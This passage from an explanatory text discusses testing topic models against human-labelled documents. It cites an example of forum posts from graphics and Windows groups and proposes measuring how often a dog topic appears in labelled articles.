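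The test therefore needs documents with labels that don't come from the model. Shahid and colleagues give an example with forum posts from two computing groups, one on graphics and one on Windows. Their model put both groups under the same top-level topic and separated them at lower levels, where an earlier model did not separate them. A larger test could measure how often the dog topic is active in articles that people have labelled as about corgis, poodles or dogs in general, and how often in articles about leashes for other animals.
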